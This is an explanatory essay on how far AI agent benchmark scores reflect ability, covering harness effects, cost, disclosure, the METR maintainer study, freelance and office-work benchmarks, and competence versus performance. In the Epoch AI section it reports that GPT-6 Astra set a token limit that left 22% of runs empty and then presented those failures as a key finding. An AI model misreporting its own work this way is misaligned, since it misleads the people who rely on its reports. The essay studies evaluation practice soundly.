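The Princeton study used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledges that another could have given different results. The harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how few actions the agent needs compared with human players.

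ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
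|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With reasoning effort at maximum in both harnesses, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. The usually quoted rise to 99.9% compares the best result from each harness, and those two runs used different levels of effort. The difference between harnesses ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort.

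OpenAI had already argued for the Adapter's two features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). It explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so the contribution of each is unclear.

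Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly mislead readers. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Harness effects are smaller on SWE-bench Verified, but they matter there because leading scores are close together. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the largest differences from changing only the harness were 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* clarifies that these are percentage points and adds that a model's results can also depend heavily on which company is serving it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, upgraded its harness,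 test environments and token limits in February 2026. Models' scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now leaves the older results out of its main graph. Including them would have made some of the gain from the upgrade look like progress in the models.

### Failures of the model, the harness or the pair

Measuring how far harness effects depend on the model requires testing several models in several harnesses. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested up to four models in each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task. The table gives average scores for two of the models on two of the benchmarks. SWE-bench-45 contains the 45 problems in SWE-bench Verified that would take an experienced developer at least an hour, and LOCA-Bench tests long plans that involve many tools and a lot of text.

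| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3, SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3, LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1% | 31.1% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% | 31.0% | 21.0% |
| Pi CLI | 35.6% | 52.2% | 29.0% | 12.7% |
| Codex CLI | 36.1% | 30.6% | 50.7% | 87.0% |

On the software problems, DeepSeek beats MiniMax in Codex CLI, but MiniMax scores almost twice as high as DeepSeek in OpenCode. The best harness for MiniMax also depends on the task. MiniMax does well on software in OpenCode but poorly on LOCA-Bench, where it scores more than four times as high in Codex CLI. With only 45 software problems, small differences mean little, but gaps of 30 or 70 points are too large to be due to chance.

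Zhang and colleagues distinguish attempts that finish normally without solving the task from those that crash, run out of time or produce output the grader can't read. They call the share of attempts that avoid the second kind of failure the *valid completion rate*. A developer who chose a harness by this rate alone could end up with a lower score. On ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated office work that lasts several days, Kimi K2.7 had a valid completion rate of 100% in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents its valid completion rate was just 53%, but it scored 59, partly because unfinished work can earn credit.

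The researchers looked for a cause of Kimi's low scores. They found that its reasoning sometimes described an action it was about to take, but its response then contained neither an action nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12, in 6.75% of attempts in Codex CLI, and never in the two harnesses where Kimi did well. However, the lapse explains little of the low scores, because attempts with it scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without it in the same harness.

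The paper's subtitle asks whether the model or the harness is to blame, but its measurements don't divide the blame. Either could cause a crash. For many failures no division is possible even in principle, because the problem arises only when a particular model meets a particular harness. Zhang and colleagues measure this effect on valid completion with

Δ = *v*(pair) − *v*(model) − *v*(harness) + *v*(overall)

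where *v*(pair) is the pair's valid completion rate and the other three terms are averages for the model, for the harness and for all pairs. If good models and good harnesses simply added up, Δ would be zero. For Kimi in Codex CLI it is −17.6 points on SWE-bench-45 and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench. A developer could not have predicted either figure from Kimi's average and Codex CLI's average.

### Whose ability does the score measure?

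People comparing models or tracking their progress have good reason to keep the harness fixed. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran every model in the same simple command-line harness for fairness. If each developer supplied its own, a high score could reflect months of engineering on the software around the model. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. ARC Prize also favours a fixed harness because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, using only its own notes.

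The opposing argument is that nobody uses a model without a harness. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A test that deletes the reasoning after each move measures a setup that OpenAI's customers don't use. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, which ends with a recommendation to use its own programming interface, but the results from Zhang and colleagues support the central point. A common harness gives every model the same software, but the choice of harness can still affect their ranking. On the software problems, an evaluator who standardised on Codex CLI would rank DeepSeek above MiniMax, and one who standardised on OpenCode would rank MiniMax first.

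The Provider Adapter gave Astra access to its own earlier reasoning and a condensed history, but not the rules of any game. Astra therefore made the discoveries itself, and its 98.6% score is good evidence of what it can work out when it can remember its earlier reasoning. If a harness included a hand-written maze solver, the solver's programmer would deserve part of the credit. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code, where the model wrote its own maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

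Evaluators can't read the reasoning that the Adapter preserves, which makes it harder to check how an agent reached its answer.

A high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. MiniMax's 62.8% in OpenCode shows that it can solve many hard software problems with ordinary support. Its 30.6% in Codex CLI doesn't undo that evidence, but it does show how much the model's success depends on the support it gets. Claims about a product should therefore rest on tests of that product, including its harness. When the claim is about a model, it should give the range of scores across several harnesses, because a range such as MiniMax's 31% to 63% is more informative than either score alone.

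### Attempts, tokens and money

Even with the model and harness fixed, a developer can often raise a score by spending more, most simply by making several attempts and counting the best. On SWE-bench-45, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI solved 65.6% of problems on an average attempt and 86.7% in at least one of four attempts. For MiniMax in OpenCode, the figures were 62.8% and 82.2%. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on both measures, but if MiniMax's developer reported the best of four attempts and OpenAI reported the average, MiniMax would seem to lead by almost 17 points. Zhang and colleagues label the two measures clearly, but readers who find an unlabelled score elsewhere can't tell which measure it uses.

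The best-of-four score is also hard to achieve in practice, because it depends on using the benchmark's hidden tests to select the best patch. A user without those tests would have to choose among the four patches some other way.

Rankings that ignore cost hide cheaper ways to get the same result. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks at $1 an attempt and agent B solves 80% at $10. A leaderboard puts B first, but a user who can reliably check results could try A up to four times on each task. If A's attempts are independent and have the same chance of success on every task, A will solve 97% of tasks at an average cost of $1.62. If A always fails the same 40%, the extra attempts solve no more tasks and raise the average cost to $2.20. GPT-5's results on the tau-bench shop tasks fall between these extremes. Four attempts raised its success rate from 79% to 92%, while independent attempts with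 the same chance on every task would have raised it to 99.8%. A buyer therefore needs to know how failures are spread across tasks as well as what an attempt costs.

A more expensive run can score lower than a cheaper one. Astra's run without reasoning in the Standard harness cost about $50,000 and scored 35.2%, while its run at maximum effort cost about half as much and scored 62.7%. One possible reason is that an agent with a good plan wastes fewer moves.

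Low usage can also be misleading. Developers usually measure usage in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi's runs on ClawMark in Pi CLI and Codex CLI used relatively few tokens but scored only 12. Dividing total tokens by the number of successes avoids this problem, because the total includes tokens used in failed attempts.

Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of running an agent. When the model Qwen3.6 worked on the software problems in Pi CLI, the 5% of attempts that used the most tokens consumed about 83% of the total, and nearly all of the tokens went to attempts that failed. A buyer could not have estimated the total from a typical attempt. Speed also matters to a customer waiting in a chat window. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the shop tasks, but it took about two minutes per task, compared with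 half a minute for Kimi and Mistral.

### How much benchmark papers disclose

Readers can account for these conditions only if someone reports them. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) begin with two reports that used different harnesses and gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The researchers spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't decide which score to cite.

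They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents, and the public code pages for each. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much it disclosed about each of five subjects: the exact version of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. A paper's score is the average of these marks. The agent papers averaged 0.38, from 0.20 for SWE-bench and GAIA to 0.70 for AgentBench. The older benchmarks, for which the harness mark did not apply, averaged 0.66.

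All eight agent papers scored zero for reporting cost. AgentBench came closest, with a rough count of model calls, but it didn't report tokens or dollars. None of the papers got full marks for the harness, mainly because none identified its test environment by a fixed digital fingerprint. Several gave only a label, which can later point to different software.

In this pilot study, one auditor scored each paper once. Because of a technical fault, the auditor scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from their abstracts and code pages alone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three marks, and that the scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the experiments. By their own figures, removing the harness mark would lower the average for agent papers from 0.38 to 0.36, which contradicts their suggestion that this mark pulls the average down. The gap with the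 older benchmarks comes mostly from the marks for cost, failure reports and benchmark versions.

The audit covers the papers that launched these benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much developers disclose when they announce a new model's score. For those announcements, the researchers propose a short file that the harness would generate automatically after each run, listing the benchmark version, harness, settings, date, tokens and cost. A leaderboard operator could require the file with every entry and group entries that used the same harness. The date matters because companies sometimes change the model behind a name such as GPT-4o without announcing it. If a report gives the name but no date, nobody can later tell which model earned the score.

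## Benchmark tasks and real work

A score can be a poor guide to how an agent will perform at work even when the grader is sound, the attempts are honest and the conditions are well documented. *External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds in the situations people care about. As a test of software maintenance, SWE-bench is externally valid to the extent that success on its issues predicts success on the issues maintainers face in their own projects.

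### What a task loses

In the seaborn issue described earlier, the charting library mishandled missing values. In a working project, a maintainer first has to decide whether the library should instead drop incomplete pairs silently, warn the user or stop with a clear error. The maintainer may ask the person who reported the fault for an example. A reviewer may want changes to the first patch, and reviewers also apply unwritten standards, such as keeping the change small and reusing existing functions. Once the fix is in use, it may alter charts that people already rely on, and somebody has to maintain the new code for years.

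Most of this disappears when the issue becomes a benchmark item. SWE-bench includes only issues that maintainers have fixed, so somebody has already chosen the right behaviour. The agent submits one patch without discussing it with anyone. Nothing afterwards affects the score, and an unwritten standard counts only if a test happens to check it.

Designers have good reasons for these omissions. A grader needs a fixed target, and evaluators can't repeat the same conversation with a busy maintainer for 20 models. Benchmarks of office work have similar omissions. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found that each gives the agent one fixed prompt and grades one set of outputs. The tasks are also isolated from a company's policies and strategy, and removing private data may have made them simpler.

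Leaving out parts of real work can also make a benchmark task harder. A freelancer with a vague brief can ask the client what it means, but an agent in a one-shot test has to guess. A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate an agent's usefulness, and researchers have to measure which it does.

### METR's maintainer study

One such omission from SWE-bench Verified is the maintainer who decides whether to merge a patch into a project's main code. In March 2026, METR published a study of this omission. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI patches. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

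The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, since a good patch normally includes tests.

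The main analysis counted patches that failed SWE-bench's tests as rejected. Some of those tests are too strict, so METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue, although METR had not chosen the 31 patches at random.

Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only about 68%. METR treated that figure as the standard and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

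adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets 50%. On average, adjusted rates were 24 points below the scores from SWE-bench's tests, and unadjusted rates were 35 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. By these averages, they would reject about four in ten with the adjustment and six in ten without it.

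The 68% baseline is weak because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 55% and 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. At 55% the average gap would be about 16 points, and at 81% about 30. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of their own projects' code. That would raise the baseline and make the models look worse.

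The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it isn't clear whether the larger gap there reflects stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly for not fixing the issue properly, breaking other code, or being poorly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only some of these rejections concern external validity. A patch that doesn't fix the issue should have failed the tests, and better tests could catch it. If a patch works but is badly written, the test result may be correct, but the benchmark omits something the project requires. The 24 points include both kinds of rejection. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful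 chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many issues where earlier models had failed them, but its patches for those issues still fell short, only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

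The models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The evidence that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores is weak. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were state of the art at release. The study used one harness and has no results for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

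An earlier METR trial, published in 2025, found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now thinks the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising. The trial is a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a clear case in which models with respectable benchmark scores did not make developers faster.

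### Freelance projects and office tasks

Fixing bugs in open-source software is a small part of what people hope or fear agents will do. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

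*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the agent's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

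APEX-Agents, the third benchmark that Brand and Burnham reviewed, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The table shows their comparison as of February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Origin | Real freelance projects | Devised by experts, then made harder for models | Devised by experts |
| Typical output | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Short written answers | Documents and spreadsheets |
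| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much that is irrelevant | Only what is needed |
| Who judges | People | An AI model with a list of criteria | People |
| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% (wins plus ties) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test whether an agent's work is as good as a professional's, yet their best scores were 74% and 4%. The gap probably has more to do with the tasks than with the different models that set the two records, since Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the 4%, might well have beaten 74% on GDPval. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take longer and call for images, sound and video, which models handle less well than text. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* adds that GDPval's detailed instructions may suit AI better than the looser briefs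 of real clients.

Even within GDPval, the gap between two models can depend on whether ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, won 50% and tied 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten percentage points on wins but by three on wins plus ties.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra followed with 21.3% and 20.8%, a difference of one project.

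Better set-ups account for part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first evaluations allowed one hour per project and supplied little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models but at $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. If Fable 5 had spent its full allowance every time, each successful project would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $600 that the original clients paid. Actual spending was probably lower, since the organisers set the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. However, a client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

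OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal benchmark with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor. Without the scores themselves, outsiders can't tell how close either model is to professional standards.

### Which work the benchmarks cover

The 41.3% automation rate applies to the benchmark's projects, not to remote work as a whole. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, the projects include no conversations with clients or assignments that last for months. The organisers also needed work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which is why so much of it is design and media. GDPval covers more occupations, but only those done mostly on a computer. More than half of its tasks depend on web research, and some of these become outdated. For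 example, one task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but an agent can now look up what happened.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy or from official lists of occupations. They expect the most expensive models to matter mainly in a few fields, such as chip design and biology, so their benchmark leaves out government and real estate. They are promoting a rival product, but the choice of fields does depend on what the benchmark is meant to find out. Their selection suits an investor who wants to know what the best models can add in high-value fields, but it would be little use to a labour ministry, which needs to know about ordinary office jobs.

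Findings about one kind of work may not hold for another. Time horizons are based on the observation that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds reasonably well in coding, and Anthropic found the same pattern in its Economic Index report on how people use Claude. But on the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful on projects that took freelancers longer. The models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software is therefore not a sound basis for predicting which design projects an agent can complete.

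Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted that report would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many other criteria it met.

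The agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks in general, because clearly defined work is also the easiest to grade.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, and again none met the employee standard. But Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Agents will keep falling short on a test that drops the tasks they have mastered, so the result applies only to the remaining work, not the whole job.

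### Do benchmarks overstate usefulness or just lag behind it?

Much of this evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate usefulness. Maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests, and Epoch AI could not use work that met two-thirds of its criteria. If so, a buyer should expect an agent to do considerably worse on real work than its score suggests.

A more favourable reading is that benchmark scores are good for ranking systems even though they are poor absolute measures, and that the shortfall shrinks with feedback and a better set-up. Brand and Burnham expect systems that improve on the benchmarks they reviewed to become more useful in practice, though more for taking on separate tasks than for replacing whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety reports that its critic agent improved the freelance work, but gives no scores with and without the critic. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker,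 one of the METR researchers, commented that even two- to tenfold gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months.

METR's time horizons can be used to check Becker's argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes by SWE-bench's tests, but only about 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts. At Becker's rates, a later model would reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard after 8 to 16 months. Today's overstatement would then matter less, but the later model's score on the tests would probably have risen too, so the benchmark would still overstate what the newest model could do.

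The claim about ranking has mixed support. The best evidence for it comes from an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and 45 of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted only 15 and 20, respectively. It missed some obvious failures, such as a project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. Yet the judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. Both rankings were based on the same projects, so the comparison can't settle whether success on one set of tasks predicts success on another.

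METR's data are less encouraging about rankings.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | 50% horizon by the tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

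GPT-5 ranked second on the tests, but the maintainers' verdicts put it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model in the study. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because few SWE-bench issues take people very long. Still, weak code quality plausibly explains GPT-5's drop, and a test suite couldn't have revealed that weakness. Roig found a similar problem on office tasks, where newer models such as Llama 4 did not always outperform older versions despite scoring better on traditional benchmarks.

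Even when the same model leads on several benchmarks, the size of its lead can vary. In the results accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index but only about eight points higher on FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark (69.9% versus 62.3%). On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, it leads by about five points on one measure and trails slightly on another. A company that prepares briefings has much less reason to pay extra for Fable 5.2 than a design studio does.

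The first reading is therefore right about SWE-bench Verified when an agent gets one attempt and nobody revises its work. Rankings are somewhat trustworthy when the models' scores are far apart and the benchmark resembles the work in question, but not when the scores are close or the models differ in something the grader doesn't measure. We don't know whether feedback would close the gap METR found, because METR didn't let any agent respond to a review.

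### What a predictive-validity study would need

None of these studies tests whether benchmark scores predict later results at work. To test this predictive validity, researchers would record each model's score, give the models real work and then compare the results with the scores. For a coding benchmark, they could give agents new issues as they arrive in a project, including vague ones and ones that maintainers might decide not to fix. They would assign models to issues at random, because users would tend to choose work they expected the agents to do well.

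Whether a patch is accepted is a better measure than whether it passes a test, but it leaves out the effort spent reviewing and correcting the patch. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch. The comparison should allow the usual rounds of review and count the human hours spent on them. Researchers should then check several months later whether the patches caused new faults or had to be undone.

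They would also need many models. The safety-benchmark audit used about 20, which was enough to detect only strong correlations, so METR's five would be far too few. Each model should use the same harness in the benchmark and at work.

Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so nearly any benchmark will seem to predict usefulness if the study covers several years of models. To avoid this, the researchers would have to compare models released at about the same time. If the scores didn't predict which of those models did better at work, a buyer could choose the newest model and ignore the benchmark.

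## Performance and competence

A benchmark score counts an agent's successes, while calling the agent competent is a claim about what produced them. A company can find an agent useful without knowing why it succeeds, but the reason starts to matter when the work changes. Good results on one codebase predict good results on the next only if whatever produced them will work there too.

### What speakers know and what they say

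The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as the internal rules and states behind a capacity, and performance as what the system does when prompted to use them. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people easily follow "The dog who bit the cat barked" but struggle to follow a sentence that nests several such clauses, because they run out of working memory even though they know the grammar. By contrast, someone who speaks only English can't follow Mandarin because they lack the competence.

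Firestone, a psychologist, wants people who compare humans with machines to take the same care, and he borrows his methods from research on infants and animals. When researchers show babies objects that float without support, they stare for longer, as if surprised. They know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this when they drop their favourite toys. Chimpanzees, by contrast, did poorly even when researchers removed a physical obstacle. They may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity.

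In both cases, researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested again. The harness comparisons described earlier did the same for agents, and MiniMax M3 solved far more software problems in one harness than in another.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the word "know", which some readers may think applies only to people. A student can do well in an exam without competence by cheating, or do badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for good performance without competence.

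### Failures that come from the test

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model that fails a test of a capacity always lacks that capacity. They describe three ways a model can have the capacity and still fail.

A model may fail a test because the test demands something besides the capacity being measured. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, researchers can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because the model doesn't have to make an explicit judgement about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the similar example of a model that can't answer a test about someone's false beliefs in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the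 right completion.

The model may also fail because it is given too little computation. In one test question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. An experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated steps preferred "jars" after a few steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, with no other change to the model or the question.

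Finally, one process in the model can interfere with another. Researchers trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. They found networks that had already developed a general method but still did badly on new sums, because memorised answers interfered with it until later training removed them.

Comparisons with people can also mislead. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Evaluators may also expect perfection from a model while excusing human slips, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests either excusing some of the models' slips too or counting people's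 slips under matched conditions. METR did something like the second when it compared models' patches against the rate at which maintainers accepted human-written ones.

Taken too far, this reasoning could excuse any failure. Anyone who claims that a system has hidden competence should therefore name the obstacle and predict that the system will succeed without it. The obstacle must also be separate from the skill being tested. If a task is meant to test whether an agent can navigate an unfamiliar codebase, poor searching is one of the failures the test should detect.

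### From success to capacity

People who infer a capacity from a benchmark score usually rely on an argument of this form:

1. The task requires capacity *C*.
2. The system did the task.
3. So the system has *C*.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Faulty graders cast doubt on whether the system did the task, but the claim that the task requires *C* usually gets less scrutiny. *PACE* (2026), a paper on predicting agents' scores from cheaper tests, lists planning, code generation and verification among the capabilities that SWE-bench requires. That is a fair description of how a human programmer would do the task, but "requires" is a stronger claim, since it means that nothing could do the task without them.

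The philosopher Ned Block published a counterexample to this kind of claim in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own.

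An agent could work in the same way. Suppose someone stores a sequence of actions for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, specifying which file to open, which lines to replace and when to run the tests. The agent recognises the issue and replays the sequence. Its patches are correct, so a sound grader should pass them, but the agent cannot plan or verify anything.

Replaying becomes impractical when the environment can respond in different ways, because the agent needs an entry for every possible history. If any of 10 things could happen at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories, far too many to store, whereas 500 fixed sequences would fit on a phone. The premise that a task requires *C* is therefore weakest for small public benchmarks with predictable environments, and more plausible for large sets of new tasks in which the environment can respond in many ways.

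A system can also get the same results as people by a different method. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that feedback mechanisms that earlier work had thought necessary for a visual reasoning task might not be. To fix a software fault, an agent might generate a hundred patches, test each one and keep whichever works, where a person would think about the cause. The agent's success shows that it has *C* if *C* is the ability to repair faults when good tests are available, but not if *C* is the ability to diagnose faults, because the task doesn't require diagnosis.

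Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing such an agent merely because its method isn't human, a bias they call *mechanistic chauvinism*. They compare two systems that add numbers. One looks up memorised sums, so it fails on any sum it hasn't stored. The other follows a general method of addition that no person uses, and Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny that it can add. They judge a method by how general it is rather than how closely it resembles ours.

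Since few tasks strictly require a capacity, it is better to ask how much a success should raise our confidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of *C* after a pass = odds of *C* before × P(pass | *C*) / P(pass | no *C*)

Suppose a system is equally likely to have *C* or lack it, and a system with *C* would pass 80% of the time. If a system without *C* would pass only 5% of the time, one pass raises the probability of *C* to 94%. If the published fix is available to the system and a system without *C* would pass 60% of the time, one pass raises the probability to only 57%. Further passes add little evidence for *C* if the same exposure to published fixes explains them all.

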